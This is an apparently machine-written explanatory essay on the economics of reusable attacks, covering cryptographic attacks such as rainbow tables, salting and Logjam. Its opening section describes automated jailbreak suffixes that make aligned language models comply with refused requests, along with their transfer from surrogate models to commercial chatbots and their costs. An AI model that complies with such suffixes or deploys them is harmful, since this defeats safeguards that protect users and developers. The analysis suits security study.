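# Reusable attacks on AI models: universal perturbations, transferable jailbreaks and what an attack costs

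## What an attack costs when it can be reused

A reusable attack on a machine-learning model is one that an attacker develops once and then applies to many inputs, requests or models. It may be a faint pattern that makes an image classifier mislabel most photographs, or a string of characters that makes a chatbot answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Cryptographers met the same situation decades earlier, for instance with precomputed password tables, which take a great deal of computation to build and very little to consult. In such cases the first success takes far more effort than the thousandth, and quoting the effort for one where the other matters gives a false idea of how well a system resists attack.

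### Attacks on models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The classic target is an image classifier, a program that assigns a label to a picture. The attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the label changes. Random noise of the same size rarely changes the label, so the attacker has to search for the right alteration, usually by solving an optimization problem with full knowledge of the model.

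A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. People wrote the early ones by hand, which took ingenuity and a lot of trial and error. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated the work in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their program searches for an adversarial suffix, a string that the attacker appends to a request so that the model complies. The search is harder than with images because text is made of discrete units, which can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixel values can.

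The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of requests, on which an attack works. An attack that works on one attempt in ten gets through on about 65% of requests if the attacker can make ten independent attempts per request. Researchers also define success differently. Against Vicuna, a small open model, Zou and colleagues report 99 successes out of 100 when the model has to produce a harmful behaviour, and 88 out of 100 when its output has to match a target string exactly.

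### Reuse across inputs and reuse across models

An attack is universal when one perturbation, suffix or prompt works on most inputs or requests. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, gave the idea an exact form for images. Write k(x) for the label that a classifier assigns to an image x. A perturbation v is universal if it meets two conditions:

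- its size stays under a limit, ‖v‖ ≤ ξ;
- for an image x drawn at random from natural images, the probability that k(x + v) differs from k(x) is at least 1 − δ.

Here ξ limits the perturbation so that it stays hard to see, and δ is the share of images on which the attack may fail. Once attackers have a universal perturbation, they can attack a new image by simply adding it, instead of solving a new optimization problem for each image as ordinary adversarial examples require. For language models, "most images" becomes "most requests". Each study sets its own threshold for "most", so two jailbreaks called "universal" may work on quite different shares of requests.

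An attack transfers when it works on a model other than the one used to compute it. Transfer matters because the companies that run commercial models keep the weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) private. An attacker can instead compute the attack on a surrogate, a model whose weights they have, and then try it on the target. Zou and colleagues computed suffixes on small open models and tried them on the commercial chatbots of 2023, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% on Claude. They suspect that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna, one of the surrogates, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

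An attack can work across many inputs without working across models, or the reverse. A perturbation made for one photograph may fool several networks, and a suffix that works on nearly every request to one model may be useless on another. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call their perturbations "doubly universal" because the same perturbation worked on new images and, to some extent, on other networks.

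### The average cost of a success

Four quantities are enough for a simple cost model. Let F be the one-time cost, which is what the attacker spends to find or compute the attack before its first use. Let m be the marginal cost, what each further use costs. Let s be the success rate per attempt, and n the number of uses. The attacker spends F + nm in total and can expect ns successes, so the average cost per success is

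F/(ns) + m/s.

The first term shrinks as n grows, so the average falls towards the second term, which does not depend on n.

Take some invented numbers: F = $300, m = $0.05 and s = 0.75.

| Uses (n) | Total spending | Expected successes | Average cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300.05 | 0.75 | $400.07 |
| 10 | $300.50 | 7.5 | $40.07 |
| 100 | $305 | 75 | $4.07 |
| 1,000 | $350 | 750 | $0.47 |
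| 10,000 | $800 | 7,500 | $0.11 |

A single use costs about $400 per success rather than $300 because one in four such attackers pays and gets nothing. At a thousand uses, the same attack costs about 47 cents per success, and with more uses the price can fall to a little under 7 cents. Two testers could honestly publish prices more than 800 times apart for the same attack because one ran it once and the other ran it a thousand times. A price per success for a reusable attack therefore means almost nothing unless the number of uses is reported with it.

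Poor transfer lowers s, which divides both terms of the formula. With the same invented prices and the two success rates that Zou and colleagues measured, treated as rates per attempt, a success at a thousand uses costs about $0.42 at 84% and about $16.67 at 2.1%. More reuse can't close that gap, because the floor on the cost per success is also 40 times higher at the lower rate.

F also depends on who is attacking. Somebody who copies a finished attack from a public website has a one-time cost of roughly zero, so their cost per use starts at the floor. The formula covers a single attacker's costs, and for a published attack it may make more sense for n to count the uses by everyone who has read it.

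### Work factor

An older measure from security engineering is a system's work factor, the effort needed to break it, which the designer compares with the resources of a likely attacker. A person typing guesses would need a long time to try all 26^4 = 456,976 four-letter passwords, but a machine that tries a million a second would need less than half a second. The modern version is *security strength*, which NIST, the US standards institute, defines as a number associated with the amount of work needed to break a cryptographic algorithm or system. If the break takes 2^N operations, the strength is N bits.

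The word "break" in the definition is ambiguous because it does not specify how many targets are broken, and many attacks break more than one. The cryptographer Bernstein (2015), in *Break a dozen secret keys, get a million more for free*, gives the example of 160-bit elliptic-curve keys, a kind of public key. Breaking one key takes about 2^80 operations, while breaking a million takes about 2^90 in total, or 2^70 per key. The system's strength can therefore correctly be given as 80 bits, for breaking a single key, or 70 bits, for the average work per key when breaking a million. People who quote the first figure as though it were the second overstate the attacker's work per key by a factor of about a thousand.

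Attacking many keys together can reduce the work of finding the first key or only the later ones, depending on the attack. With elliptic-curve keys, the first key still takes the full 2^80 operations, and only later keys take much less. With secret keys for an 80-bit cipher, an attacker who will accept any user's key can collect material from 2^20 users (about a million) and check each guess against all of them at once. Finding the first key then takes about 2^60 operations, a millionth of the work needed to find the key of a user chosen in advance.

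Another of Bernstein's examples matches the cost formula almost term by term. Forging a signature under a 1024-bit RSA key is commonly estimated to take 2^80 operations, but the algorithm behind that estimate finds the secret key, which lets the attacker forge any number of signatures. Each forgery therefore takes one ordinary signing operation plus a share of the 2^80, or m + F/n with s equal to one.

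Bernstein distrusts the whole approach of choosing key sizes by weighing an attacker's costs against the gains, which he calls the "attacker economist" philosophy, so he does not conclude that designers should do the division more carefully. Real attackers sometimes go ahead at a loss, nobody estimates their gains well, and the calculation leaves out any harm to the victim beyond those gains. He recommends choosing keys so large that even one break is infeasible, so it doesn't matter whether later breaks would cost less.

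This advice is good for cipher designers, who can make F enormous by lengthening the key, with little extra burden on users. Neural networks have no comparable setting. Zou and colleagues observed in 2023 that engineers almost never deployed the best defences against adversarial images, because the defences were computationally inefficient, lowered accuracy on normal inputs and usually covered only a narrow class of attack. Where F is within an attacker's budget, it still has to be divided by n, and Bernstein's objections are best read as a warning about how far to trust the result.

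### Herley's argument about scale

The best-known study of how attackers spread a fixed cost over many victims is about ordinary cybercrime. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) asks why most Internet users who neglect basic precautions aren't constantly harmed, if security is only as strong as its weakest link. His explanation is that attackers have costs, which grow in two different ways.

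For a scalable attack, such as spam, doubling the number of users attacked less than doubles the cost, so C(2N) < 2C(N), where C(N) is the cost of attacking N users. A non-scalable attack takes effort for each victim, so C(2N) = 2C(N). Herley illustrates the difference with a documented spam campaign of 350 million messages that brought in $2,800. If the spammer just broke even, the campaign also cost $2,800. For the same money, a targeted attacker who spends one hour per victim, valued at the minimum wage, reaches 386 people, so the spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many.

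To earn as much as the spammer, the targeted attacker has to make up the difference in yield (the share of victims who succumb) or in value per victim. With the subscript t for targeted and s for scalable, the condition is

Y_t/Y_s ≥ (N_s/N_t) × (V_s/V_t).

A higher success rate alone can hardly make up for a targeted attack's smaller reach. In one experiment that Herley cites, generic phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and personalized ones fooled 72%. That is a 4.5-fold improvement, but the targeted attacker reaches 100,000 times fewer people. The attacker must therefore find victims worth far more than average, and be able to identify them. Such people are rare, since only 1.8% of Americans have above-average wealth. Everyone else isn't worth the effort of an attack that takes work for each victim, which is why most users never meet most attacks, however careless they are.

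On Herley's figures, personalizing a mass attack doesn't make targeting profitable either. In the spam example, a 4.5-fold gain in yield would justify spending only about two thousandths of a cent more per message, which rules out any human labour. Hetzel, Nemes and Müller-Quade (2026) remark in passing, without giving figures, in *Attack Once, Compromise All?* that this may no longer hold now that AI can do the personalizing. The point is fair, because Herley's conclusion depends on the cost of per-victim effort, and software that writes a plausible personal letter changes that cost.

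The same distinction applies to jailbreaks. Someone who must rework a prompt by hand for each request is like the targeted attacker. If the rework costs $20 a time (again an invented figure) and succeeds three times in four, the average cost per success never falls below about $27. A universal suffix is more like spam, because a script can paste it onto any request.

Under the cost model above, C(n) = F + nm, any attack with a one-time cost passes the weak form of Herley's test, but the margin depends on the number of uses. With F = $300 and m = $0.05, going from 1,000 to 2,000 uses raises the total cost by 14%, while going from 100,000 to 200,000 raises it by 94%, which is nearly linear. The change comes around n = F/m, or 6,000 uses, where the running costs equal the one-time cost. Above that volume, a defender gains more by raising m than by making the attack harder to discover, and below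 it the reverse is true.

### Reach and shelf life

In practice, the number of targets the attack works on and how long it keeps working both limit n, though the formula treats n as if the attacker could choose it freely.

Systems that look equally secure can differ greatly in reach. Hetzel and colleagues measure reach by assuming an attacker can break any single cryptographic element, then counting how many users each break affects. They compare two ways of vouching for people's encryption keys. Where everyone relies on one central authority, stealing that authority's secret key exposes every user at once. In a "web of trust", where users vouch for one another, stealing the key of the best-connected member of a network of 39,796 keys directly affects 965 others, or about 2.4%. Hetzel and colleagues deliberately leave out how hard each break would be. A work factor measures that difficulty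 but not reach, so the two measures complement each other. For an attack on a machine-learning model, reach means the share of inputs or requests the attack works on and the range of models it transfers to.

Shelf life is how long an attack keeps working after its first use or publication, and heavy use tends to shorten it. Herley (2016) points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that an attack that reaches millions of people is hard to miss, so it alerts both defenders and rival attackers who want a share. He also questions whether a script that finds dozens of victims today will find dozens more each day after that. If a defender blocks the $300 attack after 20 uses, each success has cost about $20 rather than the 47 cents in the table.

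To judge a reusable attack one therefore has to find out its one-time cost, its marginal cost, its reach and its shelf life.

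## Rainbow tables and salted passwords

Computer systems usually store a hash of each password instead of the password. A hash function is easy to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse a good one. When a user logs in, the system hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored value. A thief who copies the hashes still has to find the passwords, but can make unlimited guesses on their own computer. Part of that work is reusable, and it is unusually easy to specify how much computation is needed once and how much is needed for each additional password.

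### Guessing afresh or storing everything

The simplest attack is to hash one candidate password after another until a result matches the target hash. If N passwords are possible, the search takes up to N hash computations, or N/2 on average, and needs almost no storage. The attacker has to repeat the search for any hash obtained later.

At the other extreme, the attacker hashes all N candidates once and stores each hash with its password in a sorted table. Cracking each later hash then takes a single lookup, but the table has N entries, which may be more than the attacker can store.

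An attacker who holds many hashes at once can check each guess against all of them, as with Bernstein's 80-bit cipher keys. In a history of Unix password security quoted by the security project Openwall, Morris and Thompson (1979) noted that checking a guess against a whole password file takes essentially no longer than checking it against one entry. A precomputed table is worth building when hashes arrive at different times, when the attacker needs an answer quickly, or when many attackers can share it.

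### Hellman's tradeoff

In *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*, Hellman (1980) found a way to do all N computations in advance and store only a small part of the results. His target was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with a 56-bit key, and the attacker needed a fixed text encrypted under the unknown key. Password files often contained this, because many systems hashed a password by using it as the key to encrypt a fixed text.

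The method needs a reduction function R, which turns a hash into another candidate password, for example by dropping some of the hash's bits and reading the rest as characters. The new password is unrelated to the one that was hashed, since R does not undo the hash function. The attacker builds a long chain of passwords by hashing a password, applying R to the hash to get the next password, and repeating.

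To build a table, the attacker

1. picks m random starting passwords;
2. extends each into a chain by hashing and reducing t times;
3. stores only the first and last password of each chain, sorted by the last, and throws away everything in between.

To look up a stolen hash, the attacker

1. applies R to it and checks whether the result is one of the stored endpoints;
2. if it isn't, hashes and reduces once more and checks again, up to t times;
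3. on a match, goes back to that chain's starting point and rebuilds the chain until the stolen hash appears. The password just before it is the answer.

This works because every chain through a given password continues the same way. If the unknown password is in a stored chain, continuing from its hash leads to that chain's endpoint. Recomputing the middle of a chain when needed, instead of storing it, saves the attacker memory but takes more time.

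Chains can also merge by accident. There are usually fewer passwords than hashes, so R must map some different hashes to the same password. If two chains reach such hashes, they are identical from that point on. This can cause a false alarm, where an endpoint matches but the rebuilt chain doesn't contain the stolen hash. Hellman showed that false alarms add at most half to the expected work at the sizes he recommends. More seriously, merged chains cover the same passwords twice, and the more chains a table holds, the more often a new one merges with an old one.

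For this reason there is little to gain from enlarging a table beyond the point where mt² = N. A table of that size covers about 0.8mt/N of the passwords, which is a small share. Hellman's solution is to build about t separate tables, each with its own reduction function. Chains from different tables may still cross, but they part again at the next step. The totals, ignoring constant factors, are:

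- precomputation: t tables of mt hash computations each, or mt² = N;
- storage: M = mt chains;
- time per lookup: T = t², since the attacker may have to follow t steps in each of t tables.

Multiplying out gives TM² = N², so an attacker with half the memory needs four times as long per lookup. With m = t = N^(1/3), both memory and time come to N^(2/3). The precomputation takes N operations for every choice of M and T, so the method saves no work on the first hash. Hellman checked the coverage on a version of DES cut down to 1,024 keys. Twenty tables, each with ten chains of ten steps, covered 81.3% of the keys.

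Hellman's estimate for the full cipher shows how heavily the cost per key depends on how often the machine is used. He described a machine with $3.6 million of parts that would need 1.1 years for the precomputation and then find 100 keys a day. Over five years that came to about $2,500 a day, or $25 a key. After allowing for other costs and cheaper components, he gave $10 a key as an order of magnitude, compared with about $5,000 for exhaustive search. But the $5,000 figure was for a machine that solved only two problems a day. If Hellman's machine also had only two problems a day, each would cost $1,250, and its advantage would shrink from 200-fold (at $25 a key) to fourfold. Hellman warned that the savings require enough problems to keep the machine fully loaded.

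### Rainbow tables

In 2003, Oechslin's *Making a Faster Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off* proposed using a different reduction function at each step of a chain, with R₁ after the first hash, R₂ after the second, and so on. Hellman had used one function throughout each table and changed it only between tables. If each function is given its own colour, Oechslin's table looks like a rainbow.

Two chains may still arrive at the same password, but if one is at its fifth step and the other at its ninth, they continue with different functions and separate. They merge only if they collide at the same step, which for chains of length t happens in about one collision in t. A single table of mt chains can therefore replace Hellman's t tables of m chains each, with about the same coverage. Merged chains end in the same password, so the table's builder can find and remove them.

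Lookup changes too, because the attacker doesn't know at which step in a chain the password occurred, or therefore which reduction function to start with. They first assume it was the last step, apply the last reduction function and check the result against the endpoints. They then work backwards through the chain, and each earlier step takes one more hash computation than the step after it. Checking every step takes 0 + 1 + … + (t − 1) = t(t − 1)/2 hash computations, about half of Hellman's t².

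Suppose that passwords are six-digit numbers, so that N = 1,000,000, and that chains are 100 steps long.

| Method | Hashes computed in advance | Entries stored | Hashes computed per lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing afresh | 0 | 0 | 500,000 on average |
| Storing every hash | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Hellman: 100 tables of 100 chains | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | up to about 10,000 |
| Rainbow: one table of 10,000 chains | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | up to 4,950 |

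The last two rows leave out false alarms. Because chains merge, each set of tables covers only about 55% of the passwords. Adding three more sets with new reduction functions would raise the coverage to about 96%, but would take four times the precomputation and storage.

In the cost model, the single rainbow table has F = 1,000,000 hash computations, m = 4,950 at most and s = 0.55. If the table is used for only one lookup, it takes about 1.8 million computations per success, far more than guessing. From the fourth lookup on, it takes fewer computations per success than guessing each hash afresh, and at a hundred lookups it takes about 27,000.

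### The test on Windows passwords

Oechslin tried his tables on the LanManager hash, which all versions of Windows still supported in 2003 for compatibility with older systems. Windows split a password of up to 14 characters into two halves of seven, converted them to capitals and used each half as a key to encrypt a fixed text. The design was weak because attackers could work on the halves separately, which left 2^37 alphanumeric possibilities (about 137 billion) instead of 2^83.

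An ordinary workstation using five rainbow tables (1.4 gigabytes in total, or two CD-ROMs) recovered all 500 test passwords in an average of 13.6 seconds each. The best version of Hellman's method then available took 101 seconds with the same amount of data. Rainbow tables halve the number of steps, but that explains only part of the gain. The older version also used chains of varying length, which produced more false alarms and made each one take longer to rule out. Later refinements have brought smaller gains, such as the further factor of about two that Avoine, Bourgeois and Carpent report in *Discarding the Endpoints makes the Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Offs even Faster*.

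Oechslin built his tables for a 99.9% success rate, which took about ten times as many hash computations as hashing every possible password once. At his workstation's 700,000 hashes a second, hashing every password takes about 55 hours and building the tables about 23 days. Cracking a single hash without tables takes 27 hours on average, so an attacker who has to build the tables breaks even after about 20 hashes, provided the hashes arrive one at a time, while an attacker who copies finished tables saves time from the first hash.

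The tables lose their advantage again when an attacker has a very large file of hashes. The workstation could do about 14,000 lookups in the 55 hours that one full pass takes, so an attacker with more hashes than that would finish sooner by guessing against all of them together. Openwall makes the same point but gives no number.

Such tables work wherever the hash they were built for is used. The LanManager hash included nothing specific to the user or the machine, so one set of tables worked against every Windows computer that stored it. (Attackers can similarly reuse precomputed work against many servers that share a prime number.) The tables also stay useful until people stop using the hash. Herley observed that heavily used attacks alert defenders, but these lookups happen on the attacker's own computer, where defenders can't see them.

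### Salting

Morris and Thompson had described a remedy before Hellman's paper appeared. In the passage Openwall quotes, the Unix password program generates a 12-bit random number, now called a salt, when a user first enters a password. The program appends the salt to the password before hashing and stores the salt in the password file. At the next login, the system reads the salt from the file and appends it to what the user types.

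Anyone who steals the hash can also read the salt stored next to it, but the salt still works because the attacker couldn't know it when building the table. A table contains chains of hashes computed with one particular salt, or with none. With another salt, the same password gives an unrelated hash that the table doesn't cover. Hellman proposed much the same protection for encrypted messages, in which a random value sent at the start affects the encryption of what follows.

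An r-bit salt has 2^r possible values, so an attacker needs 2^r times as many tables to cover them all, or fewer if they accept failure on some salts. For a 12-bit salt, the multiplier is 4,096. Applied to Oechslin's tables, that would mean 5.7 terabytes of storage and about 255 years of computing on his workstation, or three months on a thousand of them. A well-funded organization could manage that, so 12 bits are too few today. A 128-bit salt would require about 3 × 10^38 sets of tables, which nobody can build.

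If every account in a file has its own salt, the attacker must also hash each guess separately for each account. If the system instead uses one random salt for all its users, tables built elsewhere are still useless, but the attacker can build a new table for that system or hash each guess once and check it against every account.

### What the theorems prove

Salting plausibly defeats precomputation, but an attacker might store data that, unlike a rainbow table, helps with many salts at once. In *Fixing Cracks in the Concrete* (2017), Dodis, Guo and Katz pointed out that it was unclear how much salting helps, and set out to prove how much any stored data could help an attacker.

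Their proof uses the random-oracle model, which treats the hash function as a completely random table of outputs that an attacker can learn only by asking for one output at a time. The usual version of the model leaves out precomputation. Unruh's *Random Oracles and Auxiliary Input* (2007) introduced a version that includes it, with an attack in two phases. In the first, the attacker sees the entire function and may compute for as long as they like, but can keep only S bits of the results. In the second, they receive the target and may evaluate the function T times. Because computation in the first phase is unrestricted, a limit proved in this model also covers every table that someone could build.

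Suppose that the password is equally likely to be any of N possibilities, and that the system draws the salt at random from K values after the first phase. Dodis and colleagues proved that the attacker's chance of recovering the password is then at most about

ST/(KN) + T/N,

leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. The second term is the chance of hitting the password with T plain guesses. The first is the most that the stored data can add, and it is S/K times as large as the second. Without a salt, K is 1, and a gigabyte of stored data (about 2^33 bits) could in principle improve on guessing by a factor of up to 2^33. A 12-bit salt reduces that to 2^21, or about two million. Once there are at least as many salts as stored bits, the data add no more than guessing already achieves.

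Dodis and colleagues conclude more cautiously that an n-bit salt and an n-bit secret give n-bit security even against precomputation. They also considered the natural way to adapt rainbow tables, which is to divide the memory among K smaller tables, one for each salt. When ST² is less than KN, this attack does as well as the theorem allows, so the theorem can't be strengthened in that range.

That work treats password recovery and a handful of other uses of hash functions one by one. In *Random Oracles and Non-Uniformity*, Coretti, Dodis and colleagues (2019, first released in 2017) proved more generally that salting protects any scheme that is secure in the random-oracle model without precomputation. For tasks such as finding a password or forging a signature, they showed that an attacker with S stored bits and T evaluations of the function is at most about twice as likely to succeed as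 one who has fixed its outputs on roughly ST inputs beforehand and knows nothing about the rest. The second attacker is much simpler to analyse. If every input must begin with a salt that the system draws later from K values, the chance that any of the fixed inputs carries the right salt is at most about ST/K. With a gigabyte of stored data, 2^60 evaluations and a 128-bit salt, this bound is about one in 34 billion. Coretti and colleagues acknowledge that the general proof often requires a longer salt than an analysis of the particular scheme would.

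It matters that the salt is part of every input. Many hash functions process a long message in blocks by calling a smaller function repeatedly. If the salt serves only as the starting value, it directly enters only the first call. For this design, Coretti and colleagues found a precomputation attack, loosely based on rainbow tables, that produces two messages with the same hash. It stores the ends of long chains together with a collision for each, then follows a chain from the given salt until it reaches one of the stored ends. For an m-bit hash, the attack needs memory and time of about 2^(m/3), rather than the 2^(m/2) designers had expected. With a 256-bit hash, that is still about 2^85 operations, which is far out of reach, but the salt does not restore the hash's full strength.

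Most of the other assumptions are easier to accept. Cryptographers have long treated hash functions as random tables for ordinary uses, although real ones aren't, and a system can easily draw a random salt. But people don't choose passwords evenly from N possibilities. If a password is among the 10,000 most popular, an attacker who tries those first needs at most 10,000 guesses, with or without a salt.

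### Slow hashing and the cost of one account

Salting doesn't change the T/N term. A thief who has the password file can read any account's salt and guess that account's password as fast as if it were unsalted. There are about 309 million possible passwords of six lower-case letters. Trying them all would take four and a half days at the 1.25 milliseconds per guess that Morris and Thompson measured on a PDP-11/70, a 1970s computer, and about seven minutes at the 700,000 hashes per second of Oechslin's workstation.

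To hinder this attack, system designers use a deliberately slow hash, for instance one that repeats the underlying function a thousand times. Each guess then takes a thousand times as long, so the attack takes five days instead of seven minutes. Checking a password at login slows by the same factor, but it requires only one hash, while the attacker must compute millions.

The two defences affect different parts of the attacker's computation. Let G be the number of candidates the attacker tries, h the time needed to compute one fast hash, c the slowdown factor and n the number of accounts in the file. If the file is salted, each account has its own salt.

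| Defence | Guessing at one account | Guessing at all n accounts |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gh | Gh |
| Salt | Gh | nGh |
| Slow hash | cGh | cGh |
| Salt and slow hash | cGh | ncGh |

A salt makes the attacker work on each account separately. A slow hash makes every guess take longer, but the attacker can still check each guess against the whole file. A slow hash alone also leaves tables with the same advantage over fresh guessing, because building the table, looking up a password and guessing afresh all take c times as long. In the example with six-digit passwords, a lookup would still take about a hundredth of the work of guessing.

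Against an attacker who wants a single account, such as an administrator's, a salt only prevents the use of a precomputed table. If Windows had salted its LanManager hashes, an attacker with Oechslin's workstation would have needed 27 hours on average to crack a password, instead of 14 seconds. Windows would have needed a slower hash, or a design that didn't split long passwords in half, to make the attack take longer than that.

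## Logjam: one computation against millions of servers

Millions of Internet servers once set up encrypted connections with the same few prime numbers, which gave them a weakness like that of the unsalted LanManager hash. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues showed in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015) that an attacker who knows only the prime can do most of the work of breaking such a connection. They called their attack on web connections Logjam.

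### Diffie-Hellman and the discrete logarithm

Before two computers can encrypt a conversation, they need a key that eavesdroppers don't know. In Diffie-Hellman key exchange, they agree publicly on a prime p and a number g. One computer picks a secret exponent a and sends g^a mod p, the remainder after dividing g^a by p. The other picks a secret exponent b and sends g^b mod p. Each raises the number it received to its own secret exponent, modulo p, and both get g^(ab) mod p.

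With p = 107 and g = 2, if Alice picks the exponent 33 and Bob picks 10, she sends 58, he sends 61, and their shared secret is 30. An eavesdropper sees everything except the two exponents and the shared secret. The best attack known is to recover one of the exponents, called a discrete logarithm. Here, 33 is the discrete logarithm of 58, and 10 is the discrete logarithm of 61.

This prime is small enough that one could try every exponent, but a better method starts from the logarithms of a few small primes. Modulo 107, the logarithms of 2, 3, 5 and 7 are 1, 70, 47 and 43. Alice's 58 is not a product of these primes, but doubling it gives 116, which leaves the remainder 9 = 3 × 3. Doubling adds 1 to the logarithm, so the logarithm of 58 is 70 + 70 − 1 = 139. The powers repeat every 106 steps, so Alice's exponent is 139 − 106 = 33. Bob's 61 doubles to 122, which leaves 15 = 3 × 5, so his exponent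 is 70 + 47 − 1 = 116, which reduces to 10. The same four logarithms would help with any other number sent under the prime 107.

### The number field sieve

For the large primes in ordinary use, the most efficient known attack is the number field sieve, a far more elaborate version of this method. It has four stages:

1. In polynomial selection, the attacker chooses a polynomial that defines a second number system, in which to look for useful factorizations.
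2. In sieving, the attacker searches huge ranges of numbers for ones that split entirely into small factors. Each find gives an equation relating the logarithms of those factors.
3. In linear algebra, the attacker solves the equations together, which yields a database of logarithms like the four above.
4. In the descent, the attacker breaks the target number down into smaller and smaller pieces until all of them are in the database, and adds up the logarithms.

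Only the descent uses the number that Alice or Bob sent. The other stages depend only on the prime, so the attacker can do them once for everyone who uses that prime.

The running times have the form

L(c) = exp((c + o(1)) (log p)^(1/3) (log log p)^(2/3)),

where o(1) is a term that vanishes as p grows but can matter at practical sizes. Precomputation takes L(1.923) and a descent takes L(1.232). Ignoring the o(1) terms, the cost of a descent is the cost of the precomputation raised to the power 0.64. Early papers had put the two at the same cost, in which case reuse could at best have halved the work per target. Adrian and colleagues suspect that this contributed to later misconceptions. Cryptographers knew that the precomputation was reusable, but many people who built and ran Internet systems apparently didn't.

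### A week of work, then a minute per connection

In the 1990s, US export rules restricted encryption software to primes of at most 512 bits. The rules lapsed, but in 2015 many web servers still accepted these "export-grade" keys from any client that asked. Modern browsers never asked, so the attack has to trick them:

1. The attacker sits between the browser and the server, and changes the browser's request for ordinary Diffie-Hellman into a request for the export grade.
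2. The server replies with a 512-bit prime and signs its message. The signature doesn't cover the choice of grade, so the browser accepts the short prime as an ordinary one.
3. The attacker computes the discrete logarithm, derives the keys and completes the connection while posing as the server.

The precomputation took Adrian and colleagues a week per prime on up to 3,000 processor cores, or about 89,000 core-hours in all. It produced a 2.5-gigabyte database. Computing an individual logarithm then took a median of 70 seconds on one 36-core machine. Many browsers would have timed out by then, but an attacker could keep Firefox connected indefinitely by sending it harmless warning messages.

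Adrian and colleagues put the descent at about 10 core-minutes. In the cost model, F is 89,000 core-hours and m is a sixth of a core-hour. The first logarithm takes 89,000 core-hours, and the average over a thousand is 89. The descents add up to as much computation as the one-time work only after about 530,000 logarithms.

In March 2015, a scan found that about 539,000 of the million most popular web domains offered encrypted connections (HTTPS), and that 8.4% of those sites (about 45,100) accepted export-grade keys. Of these, 92.3% used one of two primes, mostly because the primes came with the Apache web server and its encryption module. Two weeks of precomputation therefore covered about 7.8% of the HTTPS sites. The remaining 0.6% or so used 463 other primes, and precomputation for those would have taken the same machines almost nine years.

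FREAK, a similar attack published shortly before, tricked browsers into accepting 512-bit RSA keys. By the estimates of Adrian and colleagues, factoring such a key takes less than one core-year, against about ten for the Diffie-Hellman precomputation. Someone comparing the cost of a first break would conclude that Diffie-Hellman was 12 times stronger. But a factored RSA key is useful against one server, typically until it restarts, while the Diffie-Hellman database works against every server with that prime for as long as they use it. The more popular of the two primes had been in Apache since 2005, and about 564,000 servers with valid certificates still used it. (A base model that many companies fine-tune may play a similar part in attacks on language models.)

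### The estimate for 1024-bit primes

Most Diffie-Hellman connections on the web used 1024-bit primes, and nobody had publicly done the precomputation for a prime of that size. Adrian and colleagues estimated that it would take 45 million core-years, after which each logarithm would take 30 core-days. They extrapolated from smaller computations with the formula above, which gives a 1,220-fold increase in precomputation when the prime grows from 768 to 1024 bits.

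The team estimated the cost by assuming special-purpose chips. Sieving for one prime in a year would need about $8 million of them. The linear algebra would need $11 billion of supercomputers to finish in the same time, but special-purpose chips might be 80 times cheaper, as others had estimated for factoring. That brought the total to hundreds of millions of dollars, compared with an annual US codebreaking budget of $10.5 billion. On the blog Freedom to Tinker (2015), members of the team called their estimates conservative. After better software and a completed 768-bit computation, the team lowered the figure to about 6 million core-years and $13 million of hardware, still with a possible error of a factor of ten.

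The Logjam paper also estimated what an eavesdropper could read without tampering with any connection. VPNs (encrypted links into private networks) set up keys using a protocol with two versions. Administrators use SSH to log in to remote machines.

| Type of server | Exposed by one 1024-bit prime | Exposed by ten |
|---|---|---|
| HTTPS sites among the million most popular domains | 17.9% | 24.0% |
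| VPN, older protocol version | 66.1% | 66.1% |
| VPN, newer protocol version | 63.9% | 63.9% |
| SSH | 25.7% | 25.7% |

The VPN and SSH figures are for the same prime, which had been in published standards since 1998. Websites most commonly used a different prime.

Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe a system at the US National Security Agency (NSA) that decrypts VPN traffic by listening alone, with a target of 100,000 keys an hour. Adrian and colleagues argue that the system's requirements match those of a discrete-logarithm attack. For instance, it needs both sides of the key exchange and any password the two parties had set up in advance. They acknowledge that the NSA may have used other means. At 30 core-days each, 100,000 logarithms an hour would occupy 72 million ordinary cores. Special hardware, or several keys from one exchange, would reduce that number, but such a system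 would be expensive to run even after the precomputation.

The cryptographer Peter Gutmann, quoted by Wouters (2015) in *How is NSA breaking so much crypto?*, objected that almost no other effective attack on VPNs requires this effort. He added that the specific successes mentioned in the leaked documents involve things like stolen keys and tampered hardware.

### Ronen and Shamir's objections

The percentages count servers, and most servers carry little traffic. Eyal Ronen and Adi Shamir made this their main objection in a comment on nohats.ca's *66% of VPN's are not in fact broken*. They tried to connect to each of the million most popular websites and recorded whether the server chose Diffie-Hellman with a prime of any length. About 18.7% of the sites that accepted encrypted connections chose it. The share was 4.5% among the top 1,000 sites and 2% among the top 100. They also cited a leaked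 British document, probably from 2012, that put Diffie-Hellman at 5% of observed encrypted web traffic. They concluded that even an agency that had done the precomputation for every prime in use could passively read only a few percent of the web connections that interest it.

This is a strong objection to the web figure, but it applies only to passive eavesdropping. By the original estimate, an attacker who also tampers with connections could reach 37% of the HTTPS sites among the top million domains by doing the computation for one 1024-bit prime, including some sites that would normally choose another method. Large-scale tampering is harder to hide, however. Ronen and Shamir don't dispute that one computation works against many targets.

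They also agreed with the post itself, in which Paul Wouters, a developer of VPN software, disputed the 66%. A VPN server often answers the first message before identifying the client, and may reject the weak prime once it has done so. The scan had no credentials and couldn't reach that stage, so it counted some safe servers as vulnerable. It also left out servers that rejected every proposal, as a strictly configured server would. Only 44.2% of the responding servers accepted any proposal. If all the others were safe, the 66% would fall to about 29%, even before correcting for the first error. Wouters considers the true share impossible to measure from outside, but agrees that too many old servers still needed stronger settings.

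### Longer primes instead of fresh ones

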